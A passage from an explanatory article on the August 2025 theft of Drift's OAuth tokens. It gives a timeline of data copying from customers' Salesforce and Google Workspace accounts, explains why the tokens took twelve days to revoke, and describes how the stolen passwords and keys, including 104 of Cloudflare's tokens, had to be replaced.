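| 8 August | By now they have Drift's tokens and start copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last known copying from Salesforce in this campaign |
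| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft also affects Drift's connections to other services |

Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The tokens were revoked twelve days after the first known copying, and exactly when the thieves took them isn't public.

A record of a long chain would not have shortened those twelve days. Each customer was one hop from Drift, and Salesloft knew who its customers were. The theft went unnoticed for that long because a request with a stolen token looked much like one from Drift itself. Once the companies knew, they could cancel hundreds of customers' tokens together.

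Working out what else the theft had affected took longer. Salesloft at first said the problem was limited to customers that had connected Drift to Salesforce. Eight days after the revocation, Google warned that it went further. The thieves had also searched the copied data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable these, so each customer had to find and replace its own. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had used them, but the thieves could have used any of them to start a new chain that didn't appear in Drift's records.
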